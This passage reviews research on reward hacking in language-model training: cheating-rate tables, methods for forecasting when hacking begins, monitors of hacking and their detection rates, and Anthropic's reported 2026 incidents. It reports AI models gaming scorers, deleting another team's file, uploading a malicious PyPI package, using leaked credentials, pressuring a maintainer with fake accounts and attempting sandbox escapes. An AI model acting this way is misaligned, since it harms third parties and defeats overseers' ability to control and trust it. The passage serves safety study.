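The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and gives each one's average cheating rate across 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from the same test that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

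| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The definition of cheating is broad, covering both fooling a scorer and crossing a boundary on the way to a goal, as when an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using. The estimates are also rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, though the difference between 1% and 60% is far too large to be noise.

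Several of the newest models are near the top of the ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Claude Opus 5, but greater capability may not be the reason. Developers change many things between releases, including the data, the rewards and any training aimed specifically at cheating. Suppose scaling alone would double a model's cheating rate from 10% to 20%, and new training against cheating then removes four fifths of it. The published rate falls from 10% to 4%, and an outsider sees a more capable model that cheats less. Another team that copied the increase in scale but not the new training would get 20%.

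Developers have also tested and repaired the models they release. The tracker helps customers choose among these models, but a team setting a limit needs to know how strongly a given reward pushes a model toward cheating before any repairs. Measuring that requires holding the reward, data and algorithm constant and changing only the model's size. Yao and colleagues did this, but only with one model family and only up to 32 billion parameters.

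### When fewer cheats do more damage

Even a reliable fall in the cheating rate would not show that the harm had fallen, because the rate counts trivial and disastrous cheats equally. For example, a weaker model might cheat on 200 of 1,000 tasks, with each case taking an hour to fix. A stronger model might cheat on 50, of which 48 also take an hour each, but in each of the other two it destroys data that takes 500 hours to rebuild. The cheating rate would fall from 20% to 5%, while the total repair time would rise from 200 hours to 1,048.

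A test of 100 tasks would have only about an 18% chance of including one of the two serious cases. In the other 82% of tests, the team would see the stronger model cheat a quarter as often as the weaker one, and never seriously. If the team kept training a model only while its cheating rate stayed under 10%, it would have stopped training the weaker model and continued training the stronger one.

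Subtler cheats are also harder to count. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short coding problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. If the true rate of cheating rose from 10% to 15% while the share caught fell from 88% to 50%, the measured rate would fall from 8.8% to 7.5%.

It is hard to say how far this is happening in practice. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that several sources have seen exploits grow longer and more complex, though this doesn't mean they have become more harmful. The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* argues that the damage has been small so far because people give models small jobs. Its database, Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 incidents of AI agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe. The incidents are unverified user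 reports, and most are not about reward hacking in the narrow sense. Nobody can use them to calculate a rate of misbehavior for any model without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

### Consequences for a limit set on a weaker model

These comparisons are evidence about whether to raise or lower the limit for a more capable model, which depends on why the model cheats. They don't measure how the peak in true reward shifts with capability, so a team couldn't use them to calculate a new limit.

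If a model cheats mainly because it cannot do the work, an optimization limit set using a weaker model will probably be too strict for a stronger one on the same tasks. The team can loosen the limit in stages while watching a separate test of quality. This reasoning no longer holds if the tasks get harder or longer, and it assumes the reward is tolerable. With the poor reward in the multimodal experiment, it made sense at every model size to replace the reward rather than look for a better stopping point.

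If the exploit scores better than honest work, or takes skill to find, the limit set for the weaker model may be too loose for a stronger one, and the team can't tell by how much from tests on the weaker model. Lowering the limit by a guess helps somewhat, but removing the opportunity to cheat is more reliable when the team knows what the exploit is. When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files, cheating fell to almost nothing, though the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

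A team can tell which situation it is in by comparing models at equal difficulty as well as on the same tasks. In the invented example, the strong model cheats least on the ordinary set. But if each model gets tasks of which it can do half, and each model's c stays the same, the models cheat on 10%, 30% and 45% of tasks, from weakest to strongest. This increase was not visible on the shared tasks. The team should also record serious cases separately and set a separate limit for them, since harmless cheats dominate an average over all cheats.

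## Predicting reward hacking from smaller runs and early signs

A team can know that a stronger model will probably hack more, or less, without knowing when hacking will take over a planned training run. Several experiments from 2026 tried to predict that timing, and they are the best evidence so far that small experiments can give warning. Some forecast a larger model's run before it starts, which a team needs to set a limit in advance. Others look for signs during a run that hacking is about to increase. A team can use these signs to decide when to stop that run, but they may not help predict hacking in the next model.

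### Simulating a larger run

Deng and colleagues built SimHack to forecast the training step at which at least half of a model's sampled outputs are hacks. They trained models on LeetCode programming problems with flawed scoring. In one version, an answer could pass by satisfying tests the model had written itself, and in the other by satisfying only the examples shown in the prompt. A rule-based detector labeled every output as correct, hacking or other.

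SimHack does not simulate the model's weights. For each prompt it tracks only the chances of the three kinds of output, and it makes a forecast like this:

1. The team samples answers from the target model before reinforcement learning, to estimate the starting chances for every prompt.
2. The simulator takes the prompts that the planned run would use next and draws answers at random, according to the current chances.
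3. It weights each answer by how its reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. It adjusts the chances for all prompts, including those outside the current batch, because a successful hack on one problem can make hacking likelier on others.
5. It repeats this for the length of the planned run and notes when hacks reach half of all answers.

Deng and colleagues estimated the size of the adjustments from real training runs of a smaller model, choosing the values that made the behavior in those runs most probable.

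Because the simulator draws answers at random, it gives a range of onset steps. A rare hack may appear immediately in one simulated run and much later in another. Real runs with identical settings vary for the same reason.

In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all with the same settings. They used it to forecast eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model, which varied the order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt or the learning rate. They simulated each set-up 100 times and compared the results with ten real runs. The forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85, so SimHack mostly ranked the set-ups correctly.

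For comparison, the researchers used five real runs of each set-up to predict the other five. The average error was 23.5% and the rank correlation 0.67. The simulation predicted better than real runs of the same model because onset varies so much between runs that five of them give a poor estimate of the median, so the comparison partly measures that noise. Both methods had zero error on the set-up with the lowest learning rate, probably because hacking never reached half and the researchers then counted the last step as the onset. Without that set-up, the average error is 12.9% for the simulation and 26.9% for the real runs.

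SimHack had almost no advantage over the five real runs in forecasting early onsets, which matter more for a safety limit. The researchers also forecast the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset, and penalized forecasts that were too late four times as heavily as those that were too early. SimHack's average penalty was 7.9%, against 8.3% for the five real runs. It did better on only four of the seven set-ups where the two differed.

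The initial hacking rate alone did not determine when hacking took hold. A policy that hacked more often at the start could take much longer to reach a hacking rate of one half, and the same starting policy reached that rate at very different steps when the settings changed. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

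They also used the forecasts to choose among prompt orders designed to delay hacking, then trained real models with the four that looked best in simulation. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than under four ordinary orders, and before it began, the models solved slightly more problems honestly. This is perhaps the most persuasive result in the study, because a forecast that is a few steps off can still lead to the right choice.

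The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 each. But the team must also sample the target model heavily. The main test used 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in all, which is 17 times as many as the study's average training run generated.

SimHack works only if the team already knows the flaw well enough to write a working detector, the small model already exploits it, and the target run draws on the same pool of prompts. An exploit that the detector misses would never count as hacking, however common it became. SimHack would also miss effects outside the pool, such as the cheating that Khalifa and colleagues found on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, in models that had learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles.

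The larger model was also only a little under seven times the size of the smaller one. The simulation uses a larger model's own starting chances of hacking but copies its response to reinforcement from the smaller model. If a much stronger model generalized faster from one successful hack to other problems, the simulation would predict hacking later than it actually occurred.

### What the starting policy reveals

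An initial hacking rate becomes more informative when a team combines it with how often the scoring accepts the hack. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with other language models as judges. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes mark as correct. Before training, they measured the share p of the policy's answers that belonged to each kind, and the share a of problems on which the judge accepted it. Each training step used 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded worthless answers per step, which they call exposure, was

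exposure = 256 · p · a

A kind of answer that the policy gives 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that the policy gives 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The prediction is that the policy will exploit the more common kind first, even though the judge is more likely to accept the other.

In all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, the policy first exploited the kind of exploit with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right kind in only six of them. The judge's overall accuracy did not predict exploitation either. Policies exploited one judge in all three runs and another in only one, even though the first judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%).

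Exposure also helped to predict timing. Lyu and colleagues defined onset as a rise of five percentage points in successful exploits, sustained over two evaluations. Onset came after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the exploit, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. For six further runs, they recorded their predictions beforehand. They named the right exploit each time, and onset fell within the predicted range, though always earlier than the central estimate, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. When they blocked one exploit in four runs, they correctly predicted which of the remaining exploits would appear first in three of them.

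Before the researchers planted any exploits, only 19 of the policies' 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds. Even with a judge that accepts everything, that gives an exposure below 0.03, or about eight rewards over 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on data that contained the exploits. The results support the formula for exploits that are common enough to measure, but do not show how an extremely rare natural exploit becomes more common.

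Exposure also predicts only which exploit comes first. In four runs with two planted exploits, the judge accepted the rarer one more often, and in three of those runs the rarer exploit later replaced the one that came first. Once nearly every answer uses the same exploit, a policy can gain only by switching to one that the judge accepts even more reliably. A team that patches the first exploit it sees may therefore not have fixed the one that would dominate a longer run. The method also requires a list of candidate exploits, because a team can't measure the exposure of an exploit it hasn't thought of.

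The difficulty of the honest task also matters. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. This fits how GRPO weights answers, since an accepted exploit gets little weight when most honest answers already pass.

Prime Intellect's experiment gave a more complicated result. It asked its 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts that met a list of formal requirements, and secretly rewarded it for using the word "silver". Every version of the experiment used the same prompts and differed only in how the requirements were scored.

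| How the requirements counted | Steps until half of the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| All had to be met at once, which almost never happened | 38 |
| Only the easiest one counted, which the model always met | 47 |
| Meeting any one was enough, which the model always did | 51 |
| Average over all of them | 58 |
| Average over seven of them | 77 |

The word was equally common at the start in each case, but the time to onset varied by a factor of two. Hacking was slowest when the model could still improve steadily at its stated task. Unlike Lyu and colleagues, the company found that a very easy task also sped up hacking, probably because the secret reward was a bonus on top of the ordinary score. Once every text met the easy requirement, differences in reward came only from the word "silver". In the mathematics experiment, an exploit could earn only the same pass mark as an honest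 answer. A team therefore has to know how the reward for an exploit combines with the reward for honest work to predict onset from difficulty.

Extrapolating from common exploits to rare ones is also risky. Prime Intellect found that among words that appeared in more than about 1% of stories at the start, each doubling of the initial frequency meant a word reached half of the stories three to five steps sooner. By this rule "Tuesday", which was about a tenth as common as "midnight", should have reached half of the stories in around 30 steps, but it was still just short of that after 100. Here the rule predicted the exploit too early, but in other cases it could predict one too late.

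### The same flaw in different tasks

A team may know exactly which flaw its reward has and still be unable to predict when a model will exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added one of four known biases to a language model judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against that judge. The researchers determined when reward hacking began from two signals, a growing gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the spread of the behavior favored by the bias among high-scoring outputs.

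| What the judge favored | Onset on instruction-following tasks | Onset on health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | No hacking |

The onset of hacking varied sevenfold with the same starting model and bonus size. Two of the biases transferred fairly well from one kind of task to the other, while the other two each caused hacking on only one kind. The researchers suspect that where no hacking appeared, the model produced the habit too rarely to discover the bonus in the time available. If so, a longer run might still have led to hacking.

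They explain much of the variation by how often a habit accompanied good answers early in training, because training for quality also reinforces habits that come with good answers. They measured this with an odds ratio. If a habit appears in 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones, its odds are 0.25 among the good and 0.11 among the poor, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the habit is more common in poor answers. On the instruction-following tasks, self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and the latest onset, while the favored words had a ratio of 1.09 and the earliest onset.

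The pattern held within each set of tasks, but it is based on only six runs and excludes the two without hacking. To use it, a team needs to know the bias, have an unbiased measure of quality, and train for 60 steps to compute the ratio. For the phrases of blessing, that would have left eight steps before hacking began.

### Rates too low to observe

These predictions rely on hacks that turn up in ordinary samples. Importance sampling, EleutherAI's method of starting a model off with exploit-prone reasoning, was meant to find hacks that do not. The opening words came from a donor, a copy of the model fine-tuned to produce exploits, and the correction for how improbable they were worked like this:

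estimated rate = average of E · p(y) / q(y)

Here E is 1 if the continuation ends in an exploit and 0 if not, p(y) is the original model's probability of writing the opening y, and q(y) is the donor's. Suppose the donor writes a certain opening once in 10 samples and the original model writes it once in 10,000, and half of the continuations from it end in an exploit. Each exploit then counts as one thousandth of an exploit, and this opening adds 1 in 20,000 to the estimated rate.

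The early estimates were erratic as well as far too low, as in the discovery example. Between the checkpoints at steps 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose from 0.30% to 0.45%. Late in training, some estimates exceeded 100%. EleutherAI concludes that the method cannot show that a training run is unlikely to produce hacking.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that would later exceed a 10% rate from those that would not. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from control training on unrelated data. EleutherAI itself thinks the task was too easy. It also fine-tuned the model on examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, so the experiment did not test whether the trend can predict which exploits a model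 will discover by trial and error. The method requires examples of the exploits for the donor model and access to the probabilities that both models assign to text.

Forecasts of rare failures have worked better when the model stays fixed and only the number of queries grows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated for each test query the probability that the model's answer would show a given failure, such as useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They found that for the riskiest 1 in n queries, the negative logarithm of this probability shrinks roughly as a power of n.

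For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries each cause the failure with a probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of this minimum probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, the riskiest 1 in 100,000 queries will cause the failure at least 1.7% of the time. A test that drew one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have missed the failure.

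When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that the model does not change. Reinforcement learning violates the second assumption as soon as it rewards the first exploit. At most, a team could use such a forecast to judge whether the model is likely to find any exploit during a planned run.

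### Signs within a training run

A team that cannot forecast a run can still watch it. Beigi and colleagues looked for something that develops before hacking does, which they call PRIME, short for proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, with a set of tests that had three known flaws. At each checkpoint they showed the model a problem and a finished solution and asked about three things:

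- Correctness self-assessment: does the solution really solve the problem?
- Proxy recognition: would a limited set of tests accept it?
- Exploit reasoning: is there a specific way it could pass the tests without solving the problem?

Two other language models scored each reply from 0 to 5. The scoring guide rewards clear, specific assessments whether or not they are right, so a high score means only that the model can reason about the difference between passing and solving.

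The three abilities appeared in the order listed, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacks in at least 25% of outputs in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. To combine the abilities into one warning signal, the researchers measured the share of a fixed set of known hacks on which the model scored 4 or more for all three. This share passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. They call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and report that the signal also preceded sustained hacking at nearby thresholds. A team relying on the signal would have to choose a threshold before the run.

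The combined score also gave information about later hacking that the current rate of hacking did not. Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before the onset, grouped them by both the score and the current rate, and recorded how much the model hacked 20 steps later.

| Hacking at the checkpoint | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Intermediate | 12% | 31% | 56% |
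| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints with a high score but no obvious hacking yet went on to hack more than checkpoints with a low score that were already hacking (37% against 25%), so a team that monitored only behavior would have stopped the wrong run. The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the difference, because each cell in the table has only about 22 checkpoints on average and checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

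Asking the model directly worked better than reading its reasoning during training; that reasoning left out about a third of the exploit reasoning that the questions brought out. Searching the model's internal activations for the same three abilities found them four to seven steps earlier still.

The 40-step lead applies to a model that has not hacked before. When Beigi and colleagues took a model that was hacking 40% of the time and closed two of the three flaws, it switched to the third, and exploit reasoning about that flaw rose only 12 to 17 steps before the behavior. In another experiment, they rewarded the model on the full, sound tests for 80 steps. Hacking fell to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought the flawed tests back, sustained hacking returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

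A high score therefore predicts hacking only if the reward still has a flaw to exploit, since the model hardly hacked while its reward was sound. The team also needs known hacks to ask about and a sound set of tests to identify them. The questions work only if the model answers candidly, though the team can partly check this using the activations.

Other signs provide less warning. Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden reward among a model's outputs peaked within two steps of the point where half of them contained the word. This is expected, because if a share s of outputs contains the word, the variance is s(1 − s), which is largest when s is one half. The variance rose for 20 steps before the peak, and that rise could serve as a warning, but only to a team that already measures the hidden reward.

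The rubric-based study built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking without being told what the bias is. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps across six runs, while two simpler monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time each missed three of the six. Because the agent compares early outputs with late ones, it can explain what went wrong and show how far to roll back, but only after the hacking has begun.

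Warning signs can also appear within a single output. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a monitor on the activations of two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then applied it to versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. The monitor's estimate of reward hacking rose with the share of hacking examples, and its classifications mostly matched GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers.

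The signal's timing depended on the model family. In a Llama model it was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in a Qwen model it rose toward the end. A monitor that checked only the first part of an answer would therefore work better on the Llama model. To train the monitor, a team also has to produce a version of its own model that reward hacks, so it must already know what the hacking looks like.

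### From one model size to the next

All of these signs appear in the same model that is about to hack. The PRIME study's results by model size are less encouraging for a team that wants to use a small model to predict hacking in a larger one.

| Parameters | Combined score at the end of training | Outputs that were hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

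The study lists a 32-billion-parameter model among those it trained, but its comparison of sizes covers only these three. The smallest model finished training with a score far below the 0.35 that preceded hacking in the 14-billion-parameter run. A team that tested only this model would have seen little hacking and no early sign of it. The score and hacking rose together between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the score was an early sign of hacking only once training of the larger model had begun.

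The increase in score from 7 to 14 billion parameters may not be due to size alone. The score of 0.62 matches that reported for the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model, while the version tuned to follow instructions scored 0.74. The main 14-billion-parameter experiment used a tuned model. If the table compares a base model with a tuned one, tuning could account for most of the difference.

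The same score can also indicate different amounts of hacking in different models. A tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest score in the comparison, 0.82, but hacked in 48% of outputs, no more than the 7-billion-parameter model that scored 0.62. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the higher-scoring model's safety training partly suppressed the hacking. A threshold calibrated on one model may therefore give false alarms or miss hacking in another.

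SimHack did use a small model's runs to predict hacking in a larger one, perhaps mainly because the small model already hacked heavily under the same flaw. The small model's reference runs showed how hacking spreads from one problem to the next, and the larger model's own samples showed where hacking would start. Runs of a model like the smallest one in the PRIME study, which ended at 8%, would contain few examples of hacking to learn from.

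Prime Intellect ran a small test of whether results transfer between model sizes. It trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters under different instructions while secretly rewarding use of the word "silver". Without extra instructions, use of the word took off at step 64 in the smaller model and step 66 in the larger. When the prompt told the models not to write about metals, it took off earlier in both, at steps 41 and 53. When the prompt allowed them to optimize for any scoring pattern, it took off at step 51 in the smaller model but not within 100 steps in the larger. The smaller model's results would have roughly predicted the larger model's in the first two cases but not the third. The company gives only one figure per condition, so chance may explain part of these results.

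*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) suggests a way to predict an ability from models that don't yet show it. It reports that language models which do no better than chance on a task often succeed after fine-tuning on examples of it. With fine-tuning, the ability appears at a lower level of general capability, and more examples lower that level further. By measuring this shift for different amounts of data, the researchers could estimate the level at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They tested this on ordinary abilities, such as solving math word problems, not on reward hacking.

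A team could try the same with a known exploit, fine-tuning small models on examples of it to estimate when larger ones will manage it unaided. This would forecast a model's ability to hack, but not its tendency to do so. EleutherAI fine-tuned models from two families on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time, so a forecast based on ability would have rated them as equally risky. Without being asked, however, GPT-OSS still exploited the flaws in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

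## What tests before release missed in frontier models

The forecasts of reward hacking in smaller models all depended on knowing which exploit to look for. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones in use, also have to find failures that nobody has identified in advance. They audit each model before release, investigate what goes wrong afterwards, and change the training of the next one. Anthropic's reports on a series of incidents in 2026 describe this process in unusual detail.

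### Attacks during security exercises

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to third parties' computer systems. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

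In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and deleted a user account.

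Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its own run one at a time, it classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, it had clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

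The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. With stronger signs of a real internet, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the live internet made it abandon the original route every time.

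Anthropic identifies two failures: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though doing so could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their exercises or tried to hide what they had done.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

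### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic says its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." The auditing had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its limits.

Running more of the same tests would probably not have helped, because the audits did not include the situation in which the failure was common. The behavior appeared in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in that situation, and at that rate ten runs of a similar exercise would have had about a 90% chance of showing it.

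The presence assumption held in a weak form, since Anthropic had already seen milder versions of both failures. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then justified engaging in it. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to look for user credentials. Anthropic had described such behavior in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. But it could not tell from these mild cases how far a model would go in a long exercise that the model could not complete honestly.

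Anthropic also had a chance to choose a better version of Mythos 5. It trained one version on a few early alignment environments, training tasks that reward appropriate restraint. In one kind, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained a second version without these environments and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and it became Mythos 5.

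Anthropic now calls removing those environments a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, with more alignment environments than Mythos 5 had received. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. The biased-reasoning test did not exist when the company chose between the two versions, and the test it had used to adjust training was too coarse to detect the difference that mattered.

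After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of the situations and ran them on eight models.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempt to escape the sandbox in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
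| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

If the security exercise had existed earlier, testing the first four models with it would have revealed the problem, but their rates of 21% to 39% would not have led anyone to expect 82%. Capability alone does not explain the jump, because Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the group and its rate is far lower. The absolute figures are rough because an automated auditor built each scenario and tried to draw out bad behavior. A fixed exercise would probably give lower rates.

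Which model looks worst also depends on the test. Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did. The older Claude models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9 on biased reasoning, worse than Mythos 5 at about 4, but those that also ran the security exercise did much less harm in it than Mythos 5 did. A developer who had tracked only biased reasoning would have thought Mythos 5 was an improvement on most of its predecessors.

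The length of a run mattered too. The real incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work. When researchers replayed harmful moments and reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A short test that states the rules and immediately checks whether the model obeys would therefore overestimate how often it obeys them in a run of a thousand turns.

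### How far reward hacking explains the incidents

The link to overoptimization is in the training environments, the tasks and scoring programs that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by the spring the company was creating environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and reviewed the environments. It flagged over 10% of those in its production mix for problems such as exploitable rewards, impossible tasks and configuration errors, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms.

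Anthropic hypothesizes that the incidents were "at least partially related" to such flaws. To test this, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. The production models Anthropic put through the same security simulations did not misbehave to that degree.

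A later simulation imitated an attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%). None of the eight production models did so in any run.

These experiments are good evidence that heavy reward hacking in training can produce a willingness to attack outside systems, but they do not establish that it caused Mythos 5's behavior. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the sole cause, and its review found no single root cause. Mild biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late, so training did not seem to be rewarding it consistently.

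The incidents are weak evidence about overoptimization in the strict sense. Anthropic has not published a curve of true quality against the amount of optimization for these models, so nobody outside can tell whether training went past a peak. More optimization helped one newer model, Opus 5, whose average score for biased reasoning improved from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to about 1.7 late in it. Stopping earlier would have left its reasoning more biased. The incidents are stronger evidence about flawed proxies. A model may learn from a flawed proxy to pursue success by any means, and then do so where nobody is measuring the proxy.

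### Finding and fixing

One can also read these events as evidence that the loop of detecting and fixing problems works. The best example predates the incidents. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was adding code comments addressed to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding too many disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments to repair the reward, and resumed from a checkpoint that had not yet learned these habits, before the problem reached a finished model.

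After the incidents, Anthropic published its findings and one full transcript, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It installed a monitor that checks for escape attempts, blocks any it finds before they run, and ends the task. It asked outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). Its tests before release now include a misconfigured exercise with no solution inside the permitted limits.

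Detection was slow, however. The incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A disclosure by OpenAI had prompted Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

The first explanation of the incidents was also wrong, or at least incomplete. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms of the company, including one about a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed the incidents on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. If that had remained the official view, better containment would have seemed like a complete fix.

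The diagnosis also did not cause most of the improvement in the newer models. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it analyzed the incidents, and it attributes the decline in such reasoning to other changes in training, including cleaner environments. Those changes came partly from the earlier effort against reward hacking, so the loop contributed somewhat to the improvement, though through fixes aimed at a different problem.

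The harm stayed limited for reasons that had little to do with testing. PyPI removed the package in under an hour, and Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. The incidents were, as Anthropic calls them, "valuable warning shots," but the warning came from an attack on real systems, and the harm was small partly because these models could do only limited damage.

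### Low risk because of limited ability

Outside judgments of these models have the same dependence. In an August 2026 report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's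 internal version of the report. That version included material missing from the public one, which made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

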